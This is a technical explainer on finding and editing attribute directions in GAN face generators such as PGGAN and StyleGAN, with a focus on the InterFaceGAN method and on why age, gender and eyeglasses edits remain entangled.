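# Linear attribute directions in GAN latent spaces, and why age, gender and eyeglasses stay entangled

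## Face generators, latent spaces and the idea of an attribute direction

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learns from a collection of images to produce new ones of the same kind. A GAN trained on portraits turns a list of random numbers, usually 512 of them, into a photograph of a person who does not exist. Small changes to the numbers make small changes to the face. Shifting the list along one straight line makes most faces look older, and shifting it along another adds eyeglasses. Each of these lines is called an attribute direction, and using one does not require retraining the network.

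An edit meant for one attribute often changes another. This persistent problem is called entanglement, and age, gender and eyeglasses are the standard example. Understanding its possible causes requires knowing how the generator learns, where the random numbers enter it, and which photographs and labels the method relies on.

### How a GAN learns to make faces

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and outputs an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training photographs rather than from G. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. In mathematical terms, the two networks push a single quantity in opposite directions:

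min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real photograph, z is a random list of numbers, and E is an average over many photographs or lists. The first term is high when D gives real photographs a high probability of being real, and the second is high when D gives generated images a low one. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise the sum and adjusting G to lower it. Both networks are differentiable, so D provides G with a gradient that shows how each pixel would have to change to look more real. Early in training this gradient nearly vanishes because D classifies the crude images as generated with near certainty, so Goodfellow and colleagues recommended training G to raise log D(G(z)) instead. The discriminator is no longer needed after training.

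They also proved that if both networks have unlimited capacity and D reaches its optimum at every step, the distribution of generated images converges to that of the training images, and D can do no better than output ½ everywhere. This result matters more for editing than sharpness does, because an ideal generator would reproduce how often each kind of face occurs, as well as what faces look like. If one training face in twenty wore glasses, and most of the people in glasses were old, the same would be true of the generated faces. Real GANs only approximate this and tend to capture only part of the variation in their training data.

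The list z is the latent code, and the space of all possible input codes is Z space. Nobody assigns a meaning, such as age, to any coordinate of Z. If Z has a direction for age, training produced it incidentally.

In the generators discussed here, each of the 512 numbers in a code comes from a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, gives the example of a code with 100 numbers, whose length is almost always close to 10, the square root of 100. For 512 numbers, the typical length is about 22.6. Yet along any single direction fixed in advance, a code usually lies only a unit or two from the centre. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, estimate that a random 512-number code has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lying more than 5 units out along a given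 direction. A move of 5 units is therefore small compared with the code's length, but it can take the code into a region the generator almost never received codes from in training.

### PGGAN and StyleGAN

Most of the experiments on attribute directions use one of two generators, both from Nvidia. The older is PGGAN, also called ProGAN. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) describes its training, which starts with images of 4×4 pixels and adds layers to the generator and the discriminator until the output reaches 1024×1024. PGGAN rescales every code to the same length, so its codes lie on a sphere. It feeds the code into the first layer only, and each later layer takes the previous layer's output as its input.

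*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which changed how the code z enters the generator. StyleGAN starts every face from the same learned block of numbers. A separate mapping network of 8 layers turns z into a second list, w, also of 512 numbers. The space of these lists is called W space. StyleGAN then feeds w to all 18 layers of the network that draws the image.

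What w does at each layer is quite specific. A layer holds many channels, each a grid of numbers recording where some visual pattern occurs in the image. A learned affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) turns w into a scale and a shift for every channel, which together make up the layer's "style". The layer first normalises the channel xᵢ by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ, and then applies the style:

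new xᵢ = scaleᵢ · (xᵢ − μ(xᵢ)) / σ(xᵢ) + shiftᵢ

Because of the normalisation, each style controls one convolution (one round of pattern-filtering) before the next style overrides it, so different layers control roughly different features. When Karras and colleagues copied the styles of the coarsest layers from one face to another, the second face took on the pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses of the first. Copying the middle layers' styles transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and copying the finest layers' styles transferred mainly the colour scheme.

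W is meant to reduce entanglement. Suppose the training photographs include men and women, long hair and short, but no long-haired men. Codes in Z follow a fixed Gaussian, which leaves no region of the space empty, so the generator has to bend its mapping from codes to faces until no region corresponds to long-haired men. A straight line in Z then follows a curved path through the attributes. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can leave a gap where the long-haired men would have been and undo much of the bending. Karras and colleagues argued that training favours this outcome because it should be easier to generate realistic faces from a straighter representation.

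Two further spaces, W+ and S, come from the same generator. Normally all 18 layers receive the same w. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) gives each layer its own w, for a code of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, and calls the resulting space W+. This space contains far more than the mapping network can produce from a single z. *StyleFusion* (2021) defines style space, or S, as the space of per-channel numbers that the affine transformations output. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) used S to edit StyleGAN2, a later version of the generator, one channel at a time.

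### The photographs and their labels

Nearly everything else depends on the CelebA dataset because it has labels. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, building it from an existing collection of celebrity photographs. It has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, and each image has 40 true/false labels, such as "male", "eyeglasses" and "young". CelebA does not label age in years, so an "age" direction built on it is a direction from young to not young.

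Liu and colleagues credit CelebA's attribute labels only to a "professional labeling company". *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes a fuller description, which says the labellers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China. To test how reliable such judgements are, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently relabel 1,000 of the images. The two disagreed on eyeglasses in 3 images, on male in 23 and on young in 169. CelebA also contains 5,068 pairs in which the same photograph appears twice, and its original labels conflict for eyeglasses in 10 of these pairs, for male in 12 and for young in 190. Age is clearly the least reliably labelled of the three attributes, even before a GAN is involved.

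CelebA-HQ, the training set for PGGAN's faces, is a subset of CelebA. Karras and colleagues removed compression artefacts from all 202,599 CelebA images, enlarged and cropped them to 1024×1024 pixels, and kept the 30,000 that scored best on an automatic measure of image quality. The measure penalised blur and printing patterns. They did not balance the selection by age, gender or glasses, so faces with glasses remained rare.

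StyleGAN's best-known face models were trained on a different dataset, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), which has 70,000 images at the same resolution. Karras and colleagues collected them from the photo-sharing site Flickr, "thus inheriting all the biases of that website". They pruned the collection with automatic filters and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to remove statues, paintings and photographs of photographs. FFHQ covers a much wider range of ages and ethnicities than CelebA-HQ and has many more eyeglasses and hats, but it came without attribute labels.

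### Linking codes to attributes, and photographs to codes

A GAN trained this way never receives the word "eyeglasses". To find out which codes produce them, researchers borrow a second network, an attribute classifier, which takes a face and outputs a number for each attribute, the attribute score. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, trained theirs on the CelebA labels using ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. If g is the generator and f the classifier, then

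s = f(g(z))

gives the score s of any code z. The generator can make as many faces as anyone wants, and for each of them the code is known exactly. Half a million random codes therefore yield half a million pairs of code and score with no human labelling beyond the original CelebA work.

Every later statement about a "gender direction" or a change in "age" depends on this classifier, and therefore on how CelebA's labellers judged photographs of celebrities. With StyleGAN, the classifier is also less well matched to the faces it scores, because it learned from celebrity photographs while StyleGAN's faces imitate photographs from Flickr.

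Editing a photograph of a real person first requires finding a code from which the generator can reproduce it, a step called inversion. *GAN Inversion* (2021) divides the methods into three families. Optimisation starts from some code, often the average one, compares the generated image with the photograph pixel by pixel, and adjusts the code by gradient descent until the images match as closely as possible. An encoder is a separate network trained to output a code in a single pass. Hybrid methods use an encoder's output as the starting code for optimisation. According to *Image Inversion* (2025), encoders are fast and optimisation is more faithful to the photograph, but any method must also find a code that responds well to editing.

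The choice of latent space greatly affects how well a real photograph can be embedded. *Image2StyleGAN* reports poor results from embedding photographs directly in W but success with W+, presumably because W+ has eighteen times as many numbers to adjust. Shen and colleagues found that PGGAN handled real photographs poorly with both optimisation and an encoder, and tended to return a Western face for an East Asian sitter. They attributed this to differences between the training and test photographs. StyleGAN did much better when they optimised a separate w for each layer.

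### From vector arithmetic to an edit formula

The idea that a direction could carry a meaning came to GANs from work on language. In some systems that represent words as vectors, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried the same with faces. Their generator, DCGAN, was small by later standards, with 100-number codes and 64×64-pixel images. They picked out generated faces of men with glasses, men without glasses and women without glasses, and combined the codes. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) spells out the sum:

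man with glasses − man without glasses + woman without glasses = woman with glasses

The results were unstable with one face per category but consistent with the average of three codes per category. The same sum on pixels gave only a noisy overlap of faces, so the regularity was a property of the latent space.

Radford and colleagues then computed a precursor to attribute directions. They averaged the codes of faces looking left and the codes of faces looking right, using four samples in all, and took the line between the two averages as a "turn" vector. Moving random codes along this vector reliably turned the heads of faces that had not been used to compute it.

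White describes the version for labelled data, which subtracts the average code of all faces without an attribute from the average code of all faces with it. This gives the class-mean direction. The DCGAN sum subtracted men without glasses from men with glasses, so gender cancelled out. The class-mean direction averages over everyone, so if people in glasses are more often men, some maleness stays in the "glasses" direction. InterFaceGAN, the method of Shen and colleagues, instead gets its direction from a flat boundary that separates codes with the attribute from codes without it.

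Whatever its origin, the direction becomes a unit vector n, a list as long as the code and scaled to length 1, and the edit is a single addition:

z′ = z + αn

The generator then draws a new face from z′. The number α sets how far the code moves. If n points from young to old, a positive α ages the face and a negative α makes it younger. The same formula works in W, with w in place of z, and in W+ an editor can add αn at every layer or at only some of them. The entries of n are generally all non-zero, so the edit changes every number in the code a little, and nothing in the formula keeps the other attributes fixed.

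Shen and colleagues used age scores alone to find an age direction in the latent space of a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ. They then took a generated face without glasses and moved its code towards "old". Eyeglasses appeared as the face aged. They ran the edit in both Z and W. Over a long move, hair length and face shape drifted in Z but held steady in W, while the glasses appeared in both spaces.

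## How InterFaceGAN finds a direction from labelled samples

InterFaceGAN finds an attribute direction by classification. For age, it finds a boundary between the latent codes of old and young faces and takes the direction perpendicular to that boundary. To edit a face's age, it moves the face's code along this direction.

### From half a million faces to one vector

Shen and colleagues worked with five attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They defined the positive end of each as turning right, laughing, getting old, becoming male and wearing glasses. The procedure is the same for all five:

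1. Draw 500,000 random codes and generate a face from each.
2. Shrink the faces from 1024×1024 to 224×224 pixels and score them with the ResNet-50 classifier trained on CelebA. The same network locates the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, and the head's left or right turn follows from their positions.
3. Sort the faces by their score for one attribute. Keep the 10,000 highest and the 10,000 lowest, and set the other 480,000 aside.
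4. Pick 70% of the 20,000 at random and fit a linear support vector machine to their codes, using only the labels "high" and "low". Keep the remaining 6,000 for testing.
5. Take the vector perpendicular to the fitted boundary and divide it by its own length. The result is the boundary normal n.

Once the labels exist, the images play no further part. The support vector machine receives lists of 512 numbers and never a pixel.

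Shen and colleagues generated so many faces partly because glasses are rare in PGGAN's output, and partly to make sure the sampled codes followed the intended distribution. They discarded the middle of the ranking because the classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous faces, such as those of middle-aged people. Discarding these faces makes the labels cleaner but also makes the boundary look sharper than it is.

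*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), which appeared a month before InterFaceGAN, also separated latent codes with a linear classifier and scaled the resulting vectors to length 1. It used an encoder to get these codes from photographs that people had labelled. It also notes that most of CelebA's true/false attributes are matters of degree.

### The support vector machine and the class-mean direction

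A linear classifier gives each code z a score, v·z + b, where v is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The dot product v·z multiplies each entry of z by the matching entry of v and adds up the results. The points with a score of zero form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a plane, and v is perpendicular to it. Codes with positive scores lie on one side of the hyperplane and codes with negative scores on the other.

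Many hyperplanes may separate the same two groups. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the one with the widest empty strip, or margin, around it. The strip is 2/|v| wide, where |v| is the length of v, so a short v means a wide margin. Real groups overlap, and the usual version therefore tolerates errors at a price:

minimise ½|v|² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(v·zᵢ + b))

Here yᵢ is +1 for a high-scoring code and −1 for a low-scoring one. The sum adds a penalty for every code that lies inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary, and C sets how heavily these penalties are weighted. The solution is a weighted sum of the codes, v = Σ aᵢyᵢzᵢ, with each weight aᵢ between 0 and C. Codes outside the strip on the correct side get weight zero, so only the remaining codes, called support vectors, determine the boundary.

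The class-mean direction is simpler. With N₊ codes that have the attribute and N₋ that lack it, the direction before scaling is

d = (1/N₊) Σ z₊ − (1/N₋) Σ z₋

and every code in a group counts equally. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) computed such vectors for CelebA's attributes and warned that they would have problems with highly correlated ones, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) made an eyeglasses vector from just 1,000 faces with glasses and 1,000 without. Both works used models with a built-in encoder, so they could average the codes of real photographs.

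The two methods are closely related. *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls* (Doubinsky et al., 2021) points out that an SVM with a very large margin has a boundary perpendicular to the line between the two class means. This follows from the formula for v. As C shrinks towards zero, the strip widens until it covers every code, every weight aᵢ reaches its maximum of C, and v becomes C times the difference between the sum of the high codes and the sum of the low codes. If the two groups are the same size, this is the class-mean direction. InterFaceGAN's released code uses C = 1.0, so the support vectors still determine the direction.

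If an attribute depended on a Gaussian code only through its position along one direction n, both recipes would recover n. The codes are spread symmetrically in all other directions, so everything except the n component averages out. The directions the recipes find can differ because of sampling noise, or because the attribute depends on the code in a more complicated way.

With 1,000 codes split evenly between the classes, sampling noise adds a random part about 1.4 long to d, the difference between the class means. For comparison, an attribute that depended exactly on n·z and divided the faces in half would put the means 1.6 apart. With 14,000 codes, the random part shrinks to about 0.4. This fits what Doubinsky and colleagues observed, which was that 1,000 codes were enough for meaningful directions but the effect on the target attribute grew with the sample. The noise does less harm than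 its length suggests because it is spread over 512 dimensions, and little of it points towards any one other attribute.

### Two assumptions and the five-unit limit

InterFaceGAN rests on two assumptions, the second much stronger than the first. Shen and colleagues assume, to begin with, that for any yes/no attribute a hyperplane exists with the attribute present on one side and absent on the other. They then assume that the attribute score grows in proportion to the signed distance from this hyperplane:

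f(g(z)) = λ n·z, with λ > 0

As before, g is the generator and f is the classifier. Since n has length 1, n·z is the signed distance of the code z from the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to n. The constant λ is the change in score per unit of distance. If the formula holds, moving any code by αn changes its score by exactly λα.

Taken literally, this cannot hold everywhere. If the score is a probability, it has to level off before it reaches 1. The assumption can therefore only be a good approximation over some range, and Shen and colleagues offer a theorem about the range that matters. Their Property 2 concerns a code z with d numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian, and any unit vector n:

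P(|n·z| ≤ 2α√(d/(d−2))) ≥ (1 − 3e^(−cd)) · (1 − (2/α)e^(−α²/2))

The formula applies for any α ≥ 1 and d ≥ 4. Here α sets the width of a slab around the hyperplane, not the size of an edit, and c is an unspecified positive constant. Shen and colleagues prove the theorem in two steps. First, almost all codes have a length of at most 2√d, which gives the first factor on the right. Second, almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever way the poles point, which gives the second factor.

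The number n·z is a sum of independent Gaussian numbers, each multiplied by an entry of n, so it is also Gaussian. Its mean is 0, and its variance is the sum of the squared entries of n, which is 1. So n·z is exactly standard normal, whatever the number of dimensions. The chance of landing more than 5 units from the hyperplane is therefore about 6 in 10 million, which is within the limit of one in a million that Shen and colleagues state. Their inequality alone is too weak to give that limit. It guarantees at best about a 96.4% chance of landing within 5 units, and its bound on the chance of landing farther away falls to one in a million only at around 10 units.

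Neither route supports the linear formula, though. Shen and colleagues argue that a linear model can describe the attribute because random codes lie close to the hyperplane. But the codes for practically every face the generator will make, from the youngest to the oldest, lie within 5 units of the hyperplane, and the theorem doesn't involve the score.

### How well a flat boundary separates the faces

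Only an experiment can test the first assumption. For PGGAN, Shen and colleagues report how often the fitted boundary put a face on the correct side, first for the confident faces they had kept back from fitting and then for the whole collection:

| Attribute | Confident held-out faces | All faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
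| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The first column is only weak evidence for a clean boundary, because it covers the most extreme 4% of faces, where a loose trend would do nearly as well. Suppose an attribute's score and its distance n·z follow a joint normal distribution, and distance accounts for only half of the variation in the score. A boundary through the middle would then classify 75% of all faces correctly, and 99% of those in the top and bottom 2% by score. The actual figures for age are 75.3% and 97.9%. The evidence for pose is much stronger. Under the same joint normal assumption, its 90.3% accuracy on all faces implies that distance accounts for about 91% of the variation.

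Discussing StyleGAN's Z space, Shen and colleagues suggest that wrong classifier labels on ambiguous faces may explain the weaker results on the full set. This is plausible, especially for age, which even human labellers often disagree about. But the accuracy figures don't distinguish mislabelled faces from correctly labelled faces that the flat boundary misclassifies.

Eyeglasses raise a different problem because few faces have them. Gaussian codes are symmetric, so a hyperplane through the centre puts half of all faces on each side. If one face in twenty wears glasses, even a perfect direction would leave 45% of all faces wrongly on the "glasses" side, which limits accuracy to 55%. Labelling every face "no glasses" would be 95% accurate. The reported 80.1% is therefore too high for a hyperplane through the centre, unless the classifier found glasses on about 30% of the faces, and too low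 to be impressive given how rare glasses are.

The likely explanation is the offset b. The released code fits b along with v and uses it to calculate accuracy, which shifts the boundary towards the glasses side, but the edit formula omits it. However, Shen and colleagues describe the fitted offsets as small, which is hard to reconcile with the figure for glasses.

None of this matters much for editing, because shifting a boundary does not change its direction. It does change how to interpret n·z. A higher value makes glasses more likely, so the distance ranks faces, but zero is not the point at which glasses appear. In *LARGE*, Nitzan, Gal and colleagues (2021) ranked faces this way using distances in StyleGAN2, although their directions came from text descriptions rather than an SVM. They noted that the offset has no effect on sorting. Volunteers chose between three orderings of the same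 ten faces by hair colour, makeup, expression or hair length. On average, 71% preferred the ordering by latent distance, 22% preferred an ordering by CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a phrase, and 7% preferred a random one.

For StyleGAN, Shen and colleagues found that boundaries in both Z and W separated faces with high-confidence attribute labels well. On the full set, W did much better than both StyleGAN's Z and PGGAN's Z. Their explanation is that W is not constrained to a normal distribution, and an attribute such as glasses need not be normally distributed among real faces.

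### Moving far from the boundary

Near the boundary, edits to PGGAN's faces worked in both directions for all five attributes. The pose edit turned heads smoothly, even though the SVM was trained only on the labels "left" and "right". Edits could also move faces towards types that were rare in the training photographs, such as profiles and people in glasses.

Longer moves damaged the face, which Shen and colleagues call the distance effect. In their gender example, moving the code away from the boundary at first shows the same person with a changed gender, but moving it further produces a different person. They also fed PGGAN the vector n itself as a code, which amounts to an infinitely long move, and got one extreme face for each end of each attribute.

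This happens because PGGAN rescales every latent code to lie on the same hypersphere, so only the code's direction matters. Moving a typical code, 22.6 units long, by 5 units parallel to n turns it by about 12 degrees, so most of the original person remains. Moving it 100 units turns it by 77 degrees, and the code then consists mostly of n. Every face moved far enough in the same direction must therefore end up as the same picture. By default, the released software only moves faces to positions between −3 and +3 units from the boundary, well short of this point.

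In StyleGAN's Z space, a long move along the pose direction also changed the skin colour, and W again performed better. Shen and colleagues argue that the distance effect does not undermine their account, since random sampling almost never produces codes so far out. That is a fair defence of the description near the boundary, but they concede in their conclusion that the method may fail over long distances because it assumes linearity, and they suggest non-linear models instead.

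InterFaceGAN also applied the method to image quality, which CelebA does not label. The researchers picked out 4,000 flawed PGGAN images by hand, used them to train a linear SVM, and obtained a "quality" direction. Moving flawed faces along it gradually removed some of their defects. The researchers were surprised that the latent space contained such a direction.

The direction's effects beyond removing defects are less clear. *Diamond in the rough* (2021) found that images improved as codes moved around the hypersphere towards certain points, and for CelebA the image at such a point resembled an average of some of the training faces. A quality edit might therefore repair a face partly by making it more average. Similarly, White had found that a vector for removing blur sharpened pictures but also brightened them, apparently because CelebA's labellers were more likely to label dark photographs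 as blurry.

### Reading an attribute and changing it

The formula f(g(z)) = λ n·z combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that n·z linearly predicts the attribute score across many faces. The second is that moving a single face along n raises its score by λ per unit. SVM accuracy tests only the first claim. Testing the second requires editing faces and measuring the results, as Shen and colleagues did by scoring 2,000 faces before and after each edit. The target score rose on average for all five attributes, but this does not establish that it rises at a constant rate.

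Nitzan and colleagues used StyleGAN2 to test more closely how an attribute changes with distance from its boundary. Across generated faces, distance from an InterFaceGAN-style boundary for head pose accounted for 92% of the variation in the measured angle (R² = 0.92). They also fitted straight lines and polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 5 to predict pose and age in real photographs from their latent distances. The straight line predicted best with few labelled photographs, and the polynomials only matched it with a thousand. The relationship is therefore close to linear for these two attributes.

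Those results compare different faces, but a less prominent experiment in the same work comes closer to testing how a single face changes. Nitzan and colleagues moved random codes by amounts between −9 and +9 along the pose direction, which they took to be the widest range before images degraded. They calculated the expected head angle from the size of each move, then trained ordinary image networks on 45,000 of these edited faces with the calculated angles as labels. On real photographs, the best network was wrong by 3.2 degrees on average, against 3.0 for the latent-distance method. If the edits had turned heads at an irregular rate, the labels would have been wrong and the network should have done much worse. There is no equivalent test for age or glasses, and Nitzan and colleagues think linearity is "unlikely to hold universally".

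Higher separation accuracy does not always mean a better linear scale. Features from a standard image-recognition network separated old from young faces more accurately than StyleGAN2's latent codes did (88% against 82%), but distances in the latent space predicted age in years better.

White's results indicate that a direction can work better for editing an attribute than for detecting it. He detected attributes in a photograph by encoding it and taking the dot product of the code with a class-mean vector. In a GAN trained on CelebA, the smile vector classified 68% of photographs correctly, compared with 52% for always answering "not smiling". Moving codes along the same vector still made the faces smile. A poor encoder may partly explain the low accuracy.

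Research on language models has made the gap easier to measure. There, the lists of numbers are a model's hidden states, its internal values while it processes text. A "probe" reads a concept from them, and "steering" adds a vector to them to change the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions in three models, from the mean difference Δμ to the Fisher discriminant, a direction that corrects Δμ for the spread within each class:

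discriminant ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

The matrix Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how the numbers vary together among examples of the same class. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) gives a clearer example from the language model Llama-3.1-70B. A trained probe separated two kinds of text perfectly, but steering with it left average tool use at 1.24, while steering with the mean difference reduced it to 0.24.

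This result does not carry straight over to GANs, because it depends on the covariance. In Z, the numbers in a code are independent and have equal variance, so for the full population of codes the discriminant and the mean difference point in exactly the same direction, whatever the attribute. Sampling random codes also amounts to a randomised experiment on the generator, in which only the code determines the face. Stein's lemma therefore applies: for standard Gaussian codes, the direction most correlated with a smooth score is also the one along which a tiny step raises the score most on average. So in Z, a direction that predicts an attribute well also edits it well, as long as the edit is small and the result is averaged over many faces. This guarantee does not extend to W, where the codes have a different covariance.

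Even in Z, the guarantee covers only the score used to find the direction. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, warns that a probe may predict its target accurately by detecting something else that happened to occur with it in the data. A glasses direction in a GAN can have a less obvious problem. If the generator tends to put glasses on older faces, a step towards old age also makes glasses more likely, so a direction fitted to glasses scores will include some of that step. The direction then predicts glasses correctly, and moving along it reliably adds them, but it also makes the person look older.

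## What entanglement means and how it is measured

An eyeglasses direction that also ages the face is a plain case of entanglement. Researchers apply the word more loosely, though: to attributes that often occur together, to directions that are not at right angles, and to edits with side effects. Here it refers only to the side effects. For a pair such as age and eyeglasses, there are four numbers that people might have in mind:

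- The correlation in real images. Run the attribute classifier over the training photographs and compute the correlation coefficient between the two scores, which lies between −1 and 1.
- The correlation in generated images. Do the same with a large random sample of the GAN's own faces.
- The cosine between the boundary normals. For unit vectors this is the dot product n₁·n₂, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are identical.
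- The side effect. Move codes along one attribute's normal and record how much the other attribute's score changes on average.

The correlations describe a collection of faces and involve no editing. The cosine compares two lists of 512 numbers. Only the side effect compares the same face before and after an edit. It has two values for each pair of attributes, because the effect of adding glasses on age may differ from the effect of changing age on glasses.

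### The linear-Gaussian model

Under one set of assumptions these numbers all agree, which is probably why people slide so easily from one to another. Shen and colleagues extend their linear formula to several attributes at once, so that each score is proportional to the code's distance from its own boundary:

sᵢ = λᵢ nᵢ·z

The numbers in z are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Take two weighted sums of them, a·z and b·z, multiply them together and average over many codes. Products of different entries average to 0 and squares average to 1, which leaves a·b. The covariance of two scores is therefore

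Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) = λᵢλⱼ (nᵢ·nⱼ)

or, for all the attributes together, Λ NᵀN Λ, where the columns of N are the normals and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the λs. Each normal has length 1, so the standard deviation of sᵢ is just λᵢ. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels the λs:

correlation(sᵢ, sⱼ) = nᵢ·nⱼ

The cosine between two attributes' normals therefore equals the correlation between their scores. Moving a code by α along nᵢ changes the score for attribute i by αλᵢ and, as a side effect, the score for attribute j by αλⱼ(nᵢ·nⱼ). In this model, editing one attribute leaves the other unchanged exactly when their normals are at right angles, which is also exactly when the two attributes are uncorrelated among generated faces. If the GAN also reproduces its training distribution perfectly, the attributes have the same correlation in the training photographs.

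If the cosine between the eyeglasses and age normals in this model is 0.38, random codes one unit farther along the eyeglasses normal are on average 0.38 units farther along the age normal. Editing a code by moving it one unit along the eyeglasses normal shifts it by that same amount along the age normal, whatever the face. A 3-unit move towards glasses therefore shifts the code 1.14 units towards old age, enough to take a face from the middle of the age ranking to about the 87th percentile.

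In their first paper, Shen and colleagues wrote that the dot product can measure the entanglement of two attributes, and in the journal version they added "to some extent". The qualification is needed partly because the derivation applies only to Z, since StyleGAN's W codes are not standard Gaussian. In W, the normals are nearly at right angles, but the age edit still adds glasses.

### How PGGAN compares with the model

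For PGGAN, Shen and colleagues computed both the cosines between their fitted normals and the correlations between attribute scores over all 500,000 generated faces. If the model held exactly, each cosine would equal the corresponding correlation.

| Pair of attributes | Cosine between normals | Correlation in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
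| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Smile and age | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Smile and eyeglasses | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Pose and any other | −0.06 to −0.04 | −0.02 to 0.00 |

The match is good. Age, gender and eyeglasses form a cluster, while pose and smile are only weakly related to any other attribute. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so most of the pose and smile figures are about what unrelated directions would give. The figures for age, gender and eyeglasses are around ten times larger.

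The match may even be too close. In the model, distance from the boundary fully determines the score, but for PGGAN it doesn't. Under the joint normal assumption used earlier to interpret the accuracy figures, distance accounts for about half of the variation in age scores and three-quarters of that in gender scores, so distance and score correlate at roughly 0.71 for age and 0.88 for gender. If the remaining variation were unrelated between the two attributes, the age and gender scores would correlate at about 0.49 × 0.71 × 0.88, or 0.31. The actual correlation is 0.42. This rough calculation suggests that part of the correlation comes from something not reflected in the two normals. The generator might link age and gender in a way that no flat boundary can capture, or the classifier might make related errors on both.

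Shen and colleagues also scored the CelebA-HQ photographs with the same classifier and found correlations very close to those in PGGAN's output, as expected if a GAN copies its training distribution. In *SC2GAN*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared the FFHQ photographs with 500,000 StyleGAN2 faces and found clear correlations between age and eyeglasses in both. Their comparison is less direct because they took the labels for the photographs from an existing FFHQ feature dataset and those for the generated faces from classifiers trained on CelebA.

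Chen and colleagues also used the tetrachoric correlation. This statistic assumes that each yes/no label records whether a hidden, normally distributed quantity exceeds a threshold, and it estimates the correlation between the hidden quantities. The choice of statistic matters a lot when an attribute is rare. Suppose one face in twenty wears glasses, half of the faces count as old, and the hidden quantities correlate at 0.38. The ordinary correlation between the yes/no labels would be about 0.14. Two attributes can therefore have a fairly strong link in latent space even when their labels correlate weakly, and correlations from different papers are comparable only if they use the same statistic.

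A quicker check, which needs no statistics, is to average the latent codes of all the generated faces in a class and generate the face at that average. When *GANalyzer* (Fard, Mahoor and colleagues, 2023) did this, the "old" average was an angry-looking man in glasses, while the "woman" average had no obvious extra attributes. This shows what tends to accompany an attribute across the generated faces, but it doesn't measure how an edit changes one person's face.

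### Re-scoring and its asymmetry

Shen and colleagues measured side effects by re-scoring their 2,000 edited faces. For an edit along nⱼ, the re-scoring result for attribute k is

Δsₖ = average of [fₖ(g(z + αnⱼ)) − fₖ(g(z))]

where fₖ is the classifier's score for attribute k. If k is the target, the result is the intended effect. For any other k it is the side effect.

In PGGAN, moving faces along the eyeglasses direction raised their age scores a lot, but moving them along the age direction barely changed their eyeglasses scores. Gender and eyeglasses showed the same pattern. The cosine between two directions cannot measure this asymmetry, because n₁·n₂ = n₂·n₁.

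Doubinsky and colleagues repeated the measurement with their own classifier and directions fitted to 1,000 PGGAN codes per attribute. Their age direction points towards youth, so a minus sign in the last column means the faces looked older.

| Edit | Change in glasses score | Change in male score | Change in smile score | Change in young score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add glasses | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.06 | −0.29 |
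| Make more masculine | 0.09 | 0.50 | −0.06 | −0.22 |
| Add a smile | −0.03 | −0.07 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| Make younger | −0.04 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.15 |

Some of these edits had large effects on attributes they were not meant to change. The youth edit changed the gender score twice as much as the age score, and adding glasses changed the apparent age more than the age edit did.

Differences in scale between the attribute scores can't fully explain this asymmetry. In the linear model, the two side effects for a pair are αλⱼ(nᵢ·nⱼ) and αλᵢ(nᵢ·nⱼ). They share a cosine but not a λ, so side effects on age will look bigger if the age score moves more per unit of distance than the glasses score. Dividing each side effect by the effect of the affected attribute's own direction cancels α and λ and should leave the cosine. This gives 0.29/0.15, or about 1.9, for glasses acting on age, and 0.04/0.39, or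 0.10, for age acting on glasses. The two values should be equal, and a cosine can't exceed 1, so the linear model itself must be failing.

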